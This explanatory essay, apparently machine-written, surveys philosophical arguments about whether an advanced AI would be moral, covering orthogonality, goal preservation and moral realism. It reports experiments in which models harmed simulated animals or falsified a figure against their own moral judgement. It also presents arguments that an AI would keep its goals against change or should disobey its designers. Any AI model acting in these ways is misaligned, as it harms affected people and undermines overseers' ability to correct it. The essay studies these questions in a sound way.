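# Would an advanced AI act ethically? The arguments, how far its conduct can be predicted, and what follows from not knowing

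## What the dispute is about

Moral philosophers ask whether an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would act ethically, as do researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. They usually mean a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but such a machine could do great harm, and people would be safe only if it were unable to harm them or had no motivation to.

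The philosopher Matt Lutz, in an April 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, calls these the Capacity Constraint and the Moral Constraint. He expects little from the Capacity Constraint, because AI companies are trying to weaken it. They want agents that understand the world and act on it better than any person can, and an agent like that could kill people if it chose. He thinks the Moral Constraint might fail without any malice. A sewage pipe in Washington burst after repairs had stalled, partly out of concern for an endangered bat, and most people who read the story thought the bats were a poor reason to wait. A superintelligence that needed desert land for a solar farm might likewise think the residents of Phoenix were a poor reason not to build it.

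### Knowing, doing and caring

The statement "It does not want to harm us" can describe quite different agents. An agent may know what is right, do what is right, or care about others for their own sake, and none of these guarantees the others.

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, held that an act is not morally good merely because it conforms to the moral law. In the philosopher David Velleman's summary of Kant's example, one shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants more customers, while another would like to shortchange people and refrains only because it is forbidden. Both act rightly, but for Kant only the reluctant one's honesty has moral worth. Yet he does not care about his customers either, or, as far as the story goes, about anyone else. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, whom commentators usually contrast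 with Kant, thought less of such people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, he thought that people need to fall back on duty only when they lack ordinary kindly feelings.

Altruism, the usual word for caring about others, has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism defines it as behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. A broader sense covers any behaviour that benefits others, regardless of motive. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs is altruistic in this broader sense, whatever she has in mind. Most uses of the word involve acting for another's good at some sacrifice of one's own goals. On any given day, people need only altruistic conduct from a powerful AI, but its motive affects what it will do when circumstances change.

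In a recent experiment, an AI that could recognise harming an animal as wrong did it anyway under one set of instructions, and showed no sign of caring. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and going round it, which usually used two units from an ample supply. One version of the instructions said the models would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and morality, without defining morality. The other left morality out. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the company Anthropic, drove over the animal in 4.5% of encounters under the first version and 98.4% under the second. Faced with a pig, it wrote under the first version that harming the animal was "something a genuinely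 moral agent would avoid". At the same spot under the second, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". Five other models that reason before they answer also drove over animals more often under the second version, by between 61 and 100 percentage points.

A pig in a grid game is only a word, and a model that treats it as one has hurt nothing. The good behaviour under the first version also does not show that any model cared about pigs. Brazilek and colleagues leave open whether the models spared animals to raise their score or because the mention of morality reminded them that consequences matter.

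Other researchers ask about knowledge and conduct separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model three questions about the same situation: whether it is right to report, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The third answer is still only a stated intention. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents.

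### Final goals and moral facts

The shopkeeper who wants more customers also illustrates the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it. The final goals he imagines for machines are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. A sand-counting AI might take good care of its operators, but only as long as they helped with the counting. If human welfare were among its final goals, it would have a reason to look after people who had nothing to offer it.

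Saying that an AI "wants" something doesn't have to mean that it has feelings. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Drew Clark asks whether software can pursue an objective without wanting anything. To the people affected, what the software pursues matters more than whether it wants anything.

The dispute is partly about whether a machine's final goals could be mistaken. The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Creating robots capable of moral reasoning is like parenting*, imagines robots that show moral concern for humans, other robots, most animals and also sofas. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, so either the robots or we could be wrong about sofas. People who deny moral realism think there are no such facts. Many of them regard morality as a human creation, fitted to the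 way humans live, and on that view a robot with different concerns has not overlooked any moral fact. Denying moral realism does not make people less kind, and a parent who gives it up will still love her children.

Kant doesn't fit neatly into this division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that neither he nor Hume based morality on facts independent of all minds. Hume traced it to human emotional responses, while Kant traced it to the rational nature that humans share with every other finite rational being, which on the face of it could include a machine. So a Kantian may expect much the same of a superintelligence as a moral realist does, without believing in mind-independent moral facts.

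### Whether reason can change what an agent wants

Even if an AI reasoned its way to correct moral conclusions, those conclusions might not change its goals. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning discovers what causes what, and such discoveries matter only to someone who already cares about the outcome. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn how much he owes, but his wish to pay doesn't come from the arithmetic. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions". He even said that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be making any mistake of reasoning.

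Facts still affect desires on this view. Hume says that he may want a fruit because he believes it is delicious, and that he stops wanting it once someone convinces him he is wrong. He still wants delicious things. In Bostrom's terms, new information changes instrumental goals but not final goals. Popular accounts sometimes leave this out. *What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, describes followers of Hume as holding that learning about the world should not change one's desires. A commenter objected that someone who wants to drink what they think is a glass of gin no longer wants to once they learn it is gasoline.

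Kant held that pure reason can move the will. He thought every imperfect rational being experiences the moral law as a command, which he called the categorical imperative. One version of it is always to treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Grasping the law also produces a feeling that Kant called respect, and scholars dispute whether respect itself moves the will or merely accompanies the motive. On either reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the contrast, Kant thought reason could produce a motive by itself and Hume thought it could not. Kant claimed only that reason can do this, and he doubted that any human being had ever acted from duty alone.

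Hume's view implies that greater intelligence would make an AI better at getting what it wants but would not determine what it wants. Kant's view allows that an AI might reason its way to respect for persons, if it is a rational agent in his sense. The Oxford University Press post points out that a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being such an agent. It also warns that all rational minds might arrive at the same values, and that those values might have no place for humans.

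### How present systems get their dispositions

A modern language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it by adjusting these weights, not by writing in a list of final goals. The first stage, pretraining, is imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what humans say or do. A program takes a passage of text, most of it written by people, and has the model assign probabilities to the possible next words. It then shifts the weights slightly to make the word the author used more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including sermons and threatening letters.

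Post-training narrows this down. Developers usually begin with more imitation, training the model on sample replies that show the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or program scores these or their outcomes, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Pretraining and post-training seem to contribute different things. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave small open models a series of dilemmas, asking each model what the person in the story should do and, in a separate run, to act as that person. In one story, a hospital administrator called Dana can report the true average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from the research institute Ai2,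 consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five.

Two other models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ai2's Tulu 3, share the same pretrained weights but differ in their post-training. Llama acted against its own judgment and Tulu 3 did not, as far as the test could detect. This is fair evidence that post-training determines whether a small model acts on moral knowledge it already has. However, the test used multiple-choice stories in which the models could reason before judging but had to act immediately, so haste may explain some of the contradictions. It cannot fully explain OLMo-3's, because OLMo-3 contradicted itself less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure from the story and kept the same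 format.

Rewards also leave some doubt about what a model has learned. Lutz, in the Persuasion essay, observes that a model punished for bad behaviour in tests might learn "Don't do bad things" or "Don't get caught". Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, so he concludes that no amount of training can guarantee what a model will do next. He is right, but the same is true of every other inference from experience, including one's trust in a friend, and the lack of a guarantee is not enough to predict that the model will behave badly.

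### Four answers, and where they part

Some people think that a sufficiently intelligent mind will see how it ought to treat others and will act accordingly. The commentator Majid Rafizadeh raises a loose version of this idea in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, where he asks whether intelligence at its highest might favour kindness and cooperation over domination.

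Others expect an advanced AI to be indifferent to people unless developers make a special effort to prevent this and succeed. They hold that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), and that most goals would give a powerful AI no reason to value people for their own sake.

Others think an AI could be kind even if there are no moral facts, because training or design could give it concern for people, much as evolution gave humans concern for one another. Rafizadeh reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested building "maternal instincts" into AI.

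Others decline to predict. They think general premises about minds and goals do not settle how a particular future system will behave, and that no one knows enough to be confident it will be kind or hostile.

These answers overlap more than their advocates sometimes admit. Someone can expect an advanced AI to be indifferent by default and still think it could be made kind. The remaining disagreement is then about how hard that would be.

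They disagree on narrower questions, one of which is whether moral knowledge motivates. Motivational internalists say that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If they are wrong, an AI could pass any ethics exam and still have no motivation to do what it judges to be right.

People also disagree about how much anyone can infer about an agent whose goals are unknown. Bostrom thinks prediction may still be possible. Competent designers might give an AI a goal they had chosen, an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and agents with very different final goals might still share instrumental goals, such as survival. Those who decline to predict doubt that anyone can use these considerations to work out how an actual system would behave.

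The last point in dispute is what the behaviour of present systems shows. Imitating human text is a kind of inheritance, though a looser one than the brain copying Bostrom had in mind, and it is unclear how much of what is inherited would survive in a far more capable machine. Either side can find support in the tractor experiment, in which most of the models that reason before answering nearly always spared the animals once someone had mentioned morality, but hardly ever when nobody had.

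## The view that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be moral

Many writers on AI assume that Hume was right, and that a machine of any intelligence could have any goal. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) considers Kant's opposing view that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if machines become more rational as they become more intelligent, they should also become morally better. Chalmers applies this to the intelligence explosion, in which a machine more intelligent than people designs a still more intelligent one, and so on, until the latest machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He calls the moral improvement that would accompany it a "morality explosion", and thinks we could presumably expect the resulting machines to be benign.

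People would also have less say in what those machines valued, because a machine that could reject its predecessors' values as irrational could also reject the values its human designers had chosen.

Chalmers doesn't endorse the Kantian view, and he lists several ways the argument could fail. A system could be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a machine could lack and still design chips and prove theorems. Or intelligence might influence values without making them more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain. Hume's picture fits a machine whose goals are separate from its reasoning about what is true and how to get things. Chalmers accepts that such machines are possible, at least as limited systems, but he doesn't find it obvious that all AIs will be like that, or that people are.

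### The argument from moral facts

Moral realists can reach a similar conclusion without Kant:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at finding out facts.
3. So greater intelligence makes an agent better at finding out moral facts.
4. An agent's moral beliefs shape its goals.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to have moral goals.

A blogger who is a moral realist defended this argument in a 2023 essay, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, so he has no facts wrong, but most people think he is in some way irrational. If they are right, some desires are mistaken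 in themselves, and a good enough reasoner would give them up. The blogger thinks an AI far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

He is about 85% confident in moral realism and, after going through the objections, gives the orthogonality thesis close to a 50% chance of being true. He objects to other people treating the thesis as obvious. He still puts the chance of AI ending humanity at about 8%.

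One of his calculations is wrong. He argues that if moral realism is false then nothing matters, so we may as well act as if it were true, and he uses this wager to raise his working probability for realism from 85% to 92.5%. Many people who reject realism would deny that nothing matters. But even someone who accepts the wager should not use it to predict a machine's behavior, because it is advice about how people should act. The machine's behavior would depend on whether there are moral facts for it to find, and he puts the probability of that at 85%.

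The premise that intelligence helps to find moral facts is more plausible than critics tend to allow. Nobody expects a superintelligence to reason well about everything except evolution, though such a mind is easy to imagine, and the blogger asks why we should expect it to have a similar blind spot about morality. He also compares moral facts with facts about prime numbers, which nobody can see or weigh. An AI able to take over the world would surely know a great deal of mathematics, and if it can discover facts of that kind, he thinks, it can discover moral facts. People seem to have done something similar, using minds that evolved for survival and reproduction to work out that it is irrational not to care what happens to us on Tuesdays.

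The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because mathematical mistakes have practical consequences. A bad proof fails when someone checks it, and a bridge built on wrong calculations may fall down. Developers reward an AI for accurate predictions and successful actions, which gives it a reason to get its mathematics right. It is much less clear that an AI would make worse predictions or fail at more tasks if it never discovered any moral facts. It might still discover them as a by-product of reasoning well in general, as moral realists believe humans did, but nothing in its training would correct it if it didn't.

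The blogger also points out that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, could discuss morality as coherently as any other subject. This is poor evidence that it had worked out morality for itself, because it learned from centuries of written arguments about morality. It could discuss astrology fluently for the same reason.

### Whether a machine that feels nothing could know that pain is bad

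One reader who shared the blogger's realism also worried that an AI unable to feel pleasure or suffering may have no access to the moral facts. People seem to learn that pain is bad by feeling it, rather than by reasoning from general principles.

The blogger gives three answers. An AI intelligent enough to be dangerous might have to be conscious. If not, it might still be able to work out that pleasure is desirable without feeling any. Or it might try to experience pleasure for itself, just as, he says, we would want to try "shmeasure" if several alien species told us it was the only good thing there is.

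The answer about aliens assumes too much. We would try shmeasure because we already want good experiences, or at least want to know what is worth having. A machine that wanted only paperclips might note the aliens' report and continue making paperclips.

A better suggestion is that an AI could learn about pain without feeling it. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still learn that injuries hurt others and that others hate it. A machine could learn the same from medical textbooks and from what people say. But it would also learn that people hate pain because animals that disliked injury lived longer and left more offspring, which explains why we call pain bad whether or not it really is. Humans know this explanation too, but we also feel pain, and to someone with a burnt hand the explanation seems irrelevant. A machine that felt nothing would have only the explanation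 and what people say about pain.

Whether a machine without feelings could know what is moral depends on where moral knowledge comes from. If people know that pain is bad only because they have felt it, such a machine might never have good reason to believe it, however intelligent the machine was. If Kant was right that moral knowledge comes from reason, the machine could have all the moral knowledge it needed.

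### Moral learning as part of general learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Railton (2020) gives a reason to expect intelligence and morality to develop together, even if there are no mind-independent moral facts. He asks whether an AI could reliably notice the morally relevant features of a situation, such as that someone will get hurt, and respond appropriately. If engineers built a general intelligence first and added this ability afterwards, someone could remove it without damaging the intelligence. Railton thinks the two may instead have a common basis, so that removing the moral ability would also damage the system's general ability to solve problems.

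His main evidence comes from children. A baby has to trust her eyes and ears before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because all her evidence will come through them. She has to trust other people for much the same reason. If she refused to rely on anyone until they had proved themselves, she would miss the experiences that could teach her whom to rely on. So she starts by trusting people and becomes more selective later.

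She also has to predict what the people around her will do, so she must represent their goals and beliefs as different from her own. Moral judgement needs the same ability to see a situation from a position other than one's own. The results appear as early as the second year, when children will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or promise of reward. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason.

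Railton also cites evidence from adults. Brain-imaging studies suggest that moral judgement relies largely on a network that people also use for remembering, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking, though he warns that it is too early for a definitive picture. Psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves. Railton admits that some manipulative people do very well for themselves, but they live off communities that other people keep going. He thinks that an AI built to gain as much knowledge as possible would need to be good at sustaining such a community. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to get ahead of the others.

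None of this requires a machine to have human feelings. Governments and companies have no emotions of their own, yet they can make and keep agreements. Railton thinks an AI could likewise model what people are going through without experiencing it itself, and give their goals weight in its decisions.

That last step is the most doubtful part of his argument. A good con artist understands his victims very well but gives their goals no weight except as something to exploit. Railton's evidence gives stronger support to the claim that an intelligent agent will understand other people than to the claim that it will care about their interests for their own sake.

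Children also need other people in a way that an AI might not. A child who trusted nobody would learn very little, but a language model can learn from the written results of thousands of years of human cooperation without trusting anyone. An AI that could copy itself might form a community whose members shared every discovery with each other and treated humans as outsiders. Human groups have often been generous to their own members and cruel to their neighbours, and some of them were still good at science.

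Even an AI that did learn morality as children do might learn it badly. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, responds to Railton's earlier work on moral intuitions. It accepts that sophisticated learning produces these intuitions, but argues that philosophers still need to give a reason to trust them. A machine's moral intuitions would need the same justification. Railton himself treats the matter as open. In the third of his 2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics, he asked whether the learning methods that had worked for strategic games and translation might also work for cooperative games and spotting moral issues.

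### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual reason for fearing that a superintelligence might destroy humanity rests on an ambiguity. They don't try to prove that a superintelligence would be good.

Müller and Cannon reconstruct that reason as a short argument. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could wipe us out. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes everything human minds can do and more. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to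 find good means to an end that someone else has set. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then try using the same meaning throughout. If that meaning is instrumental intelligence, programs that play Go far better than any human already have it, and they threaten nobody because they cannot think about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to think about its electricity supply and the people who might turn it off. People step outside a task in this way all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may remember that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

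But a program that can step back that far has something like general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who accept the risk argument readily suppose it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon can find no principled reason why the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

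They see four ways in which a generally intelligent agent might keep a terrible goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect on them but never change them, or change them but fail to act on the change. They find none of these convincing, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They add that they could be wrong, and that a purely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

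### Goal preservation

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers by going through the four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because he defines an AI's goal as what it acts to achieve. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goal, and thinks that may depend on its design. His reply rests on the remaining possibility, that it could think about its goal as carefully as anyone and still decide to keep it.

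Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider protecting ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. If it keeps its present goal, it might expect to make a trillion. If it switches, it might expect to make none, because its future self will care about forests and leave the iron ore in the ground. So it keeps its present goal. This is called goal preservation, and it doesn't depend on the AI being stupid or stubborn, since the AI might understand ecosystems better than any biologist and still reason this way.

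The same reasoning can occasionally lead it to switch goals. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it can find. The captor offers instead to build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its own goal to protecting ecosystems. The paperclip maker accepts because doing so will result in more paperclips.

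Häggström thinks this also answers the list of thoughts. The Go program can consider whether killing all humans would be bad. But if "bad" means "likely to lose me games of Go", killing them isn't bad, and the program is too intelligent to believe otherwise, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

All of this assumes that "bad" has no other meaning that could affect what the program does. Häggström acknowledges that his reply fails if there are moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them would make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers dispute every part of it. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't rise above its narrow goal.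 Häggström answered that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to make paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". That answer assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal however intelligent it becomes, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could question its own goals, but as Häggström points out, it would need a standard to judge them by. If the AI has only one goal and the standard comes from that goal, reflection will rarely change anything. If the standard comes from somewhere else, its source needs explaining, and the obvious candidate is a moral fact that the AI could discover and would care about. So for an AI with a single fixed goal, Müller and Cannon's argument depends more on moral realism than it first appears to. Häggström is sceptical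 of the Tall Order but does not rule it out, and he concludes that its possible truth lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

He also mentions a possibility between the two extremes, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him. Reflection might lead an AI to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on its starting point. Developers would then have to choose a starting point that leads to goals that are good for us.

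### People who change their goals

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people change their minds about what matters. They say that someone who grew up believing the purpose of life was to count grains of sand could think it over and stop.

Häggström answers that people do this because they are confused. In his view, we don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try different ways of living until one seems to fit, and others can easily influence us. The paperclip maker has no such uncertainty about its goal. He says one of the closest human equivalents is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose.

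Some changes of heart happen because a person stops being confused, but the ones that matter most here have another cause. A soldier who comes to oppose the war he is fighting may be thinking more clearly than before, but usually he already cared about other people and about honesty, and he has now seen what the war does to people and how his government lied about it. He is judging one of his commitments by others he holds. The sand counter could do the same if she also wanted friends, or wanted not to waste her life. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no other goal by which to judge that one.

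So human examples don't refute Häggström's account of an agent with one clear goal. But they suggest that an agent can be generally intelligent without such a goal, since no human seems to be like the paperclip maker. Language models may not be like it either, since they learn from text by people who wanted many incompatible things. An AI with many conflicting aims could not settle every question by a single measure, such as the number of paperclips made, and reflection might change the AI a good deal.

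An AI that changed its goals after reflection might not change them for the better. People reason their way into cruelty as well as out of it, and some of the worst political movements have recruited thoughtful people who had once been kinder. Müller and Cannon's evidence shows that reflection can change goals, but we can expect it to improve them only if it tends to find moral facts or starts from decent values.

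Goal preservation is usually an argument for pessimism, as with the paperclip maker, but it would also help a kind AI stay kind. People with decent values protect them in the same way. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies and might make us enjoy killing them. Hardly anyone would take it, even for a reward and a guarantee that nothing would happen to them afterwards, because we care about babies now. Sekatskaya argues that an AI that cared about people, and regarded that care as part of who it was, could likewise refuse to delete it, even if it could rewrite itself.

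### Values in evolved minds and in moral agents

Two papers from 2026 give newer versions of the case. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that no intelligence could cope with the real world if its knowledge were separate from its values. Any agent faces far too many possibilities to examine them all. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, which over 60 turns gives about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life presents far more possibilities than chess. Animals manage because evolution gave them preferences that pick out what deserves attention. For example, an animal can spit out a bitter berry without first working out whether it is poisonous.

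Heylighen argues that language models solve the problem by absorbing human preferences along with human knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly not add "a motor sport", because people don't write that. It also won't suggest human flesh as a raw material when asked to design a highly efficient paperclip factory. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

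He has good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling which possibilities are promising, but it doesn't follow that this has anything to do with morality. The best chess programs also ignore nearly all of those 10<sup>88</sup> games, using learned estimates of which positions tend to win, and those estimates have nothing to do with the opponent's welfare.

Heylighen's claim about language models is stronger, since people's writing does reflect their moral views. But he also says that values will always guide the models' responses in the background, even when the user hasn't mentioned them. The tractor experiment counts against that, because leaving morality out of the instructions was enough to make Claude Haiku 4.5 drive over nearly every animal. Heylighen might answer that human writing also contains plenty of people who treat animals as obstacles, and that the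 model had absorbed their values too. That answer would preserve his claim that models take on human values but make it less reassuring. He also holds that language models have no goals of their own and cannot feel anything, so on his view they reproduce our moral judgements without being moral agents.

Sekatskaya describes two ways in which future AI agents might come to share human morality without anyone forcing them to. First, moral truths might be like mathematical truths, so that humans, machines and extraterrestrials who reasoned well would all arrive at the same ones. She says this would give us a decent chance of agreement, but not a certainty. Second, intelligent social beings might tend to develop morality because it works, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies. A group whose members freely killed one another wouldn't last long, so a rule against killing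 one's own should appear almost anywhere. This second route doesn't depend on there being moral facts, but she says it works only while cooperation benefits both sides. A superintelligence that no longer needed people could lose this reason to cooperate. She therefore adds conditions, including that the AI identifies with its values and that people grant it rights, and she thinks developers who rely on threats and control will prevent either route from working.

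Sekatskaya argues that if there are moral truths, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whatever its designers wanted. It would have a duty to disobey instructions that conflicted with the moral truths it had discovered. This is partly a matter of definition, since an AI that ignored morality would be a poor example of a moral agent. The argument leaves open whether a very intelligent AI would be a moral agent. Sekatskaya also holds that moral agents are free to do wrong, so even an AI that recognised its duty might not do it.

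A machine that acted morally might still be dangerous to us, because nobody knows whether human survival is morally best. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't hold that view themselves. The 2023 blogger accepts that if it would be objectively good for an AI to kill us, then it should. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the correct morality requires only that there be as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so it would convert our matter too. Bostrom suggests that we might choose to give almost the whole accessible universe to this project and keep the Milky Way for ourselves, but a machine that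 followed that morality strictly would have no reason to leave it to us.

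## The view that an AI would be indifferent to us by default

People who expect an advanced AI to be indifferent to us think it would pursue some goal in which human welfare had no place, not that it would hate us. Most of them start from the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what minds could exist. So they also need an argument that developers will probably build a mind that is indifferent to us.

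### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. He asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes, where each point is a possible agent.

The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A highly intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would probably soon make itself less intelligent.

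Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting what will happen, making plans and finding means to ends. Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays illustrates how narrow this meaning is. Bostrom doesn't say whether the man is irrational, only that he could still be intelligent. The man could find out which dentists work on Tuesdays, book the earliest appointment and save money by declining the anaesthetic. He would regret this in the chair, because he cares about Tuesday's pain once Tuesday comes, but his planning would be sound.

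The thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, and even with moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand them. Müller and Cannon object that a machine would need a broader kind of intelligence than skill at planning to escape human control. Bostrom chose the narrow kind because he wanted to work out what powerful systems would do, whether or not a philosopher would call them rational. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that a machine able to build a shell around a star to collect its energy would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

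Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. Even if learning that cruelty is wrong gave every mind some wish to avoid it, a machine could want paperclips a thousand times as much. Second, a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Third, someone might build a system that is very good at bringing about some result but has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, so theories of how human beliefs and desires are related would not apply to it.

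In *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, the moral realist blogger replies to the point about standing desires by observing that developers can't write values directly into an AI. They train it and get whatever values result, so nobody can install an overriding desire for paperclips. That is a sensible point about what developers are likely to produce, but it doesn't show that a machine with that desire is impossible. Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not mean it is easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

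### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and begins by saying that "taken literally" it is false. An agent that wanted above all to be less efficient could hardly have become highly intelligent. An agent also couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex, and claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

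Armstrong defends the claim that an efficient system could have any ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, by asking what someone who denied it would have to believe. The denier must think that no efficient system with that goal can exist, so a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with vast resources and a million years to try. No pattern of rewards could train one, and no environment could cause one to evolve. The denier must even think that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself, which Armstrong finds especially hard to believe given what people have managed to organise themselves to do.

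He also describes how someone might build one. Humans have had an enormous variety of goals, and he thinks that if we can build a human-level AI at all, we could give it any of them. We could also give it other goals by adding a simple program that measured its progress and punished it whenever progress stopped, much as a man with a gun can make you care about almost anything. The AI could then consult an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. It would ask the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, and follow the answer. Together, the two would form a superintelligence that pursues paperclips. Anyone who thinks this couldn't work has to say that nobody could ever build an oracle, even though every superintelligence would need the same ability to predict the results of its actions.

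Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying the thesis. According to "convergence", every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. According to "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He has a strong case against convergence, because it would have to happen even when the designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. If convergence were true, a criminal who tried to build a machine that didn't care about morality would fail every time. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his arguments against incompleteness are weaker.

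Nobody needs to believe in convergence to be optimistic. Someone could accept all of Armstrong's arguments and still think that 99 out of 100 superintelligences will be kind, because nearly everyone who builds one will want it to be kind and will know how to make it kind. We can't infer how many superintelligences will be unkind from the fact that one could be. Armstrong half concedes this when he says that real AIs will come from particular teams aiming at particular goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to make a machine good. But he also writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have. A reader could easily take that to mean that intelligent machines are as likely to have one goal as another, which he has not shown.

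### Possible, easy and likely

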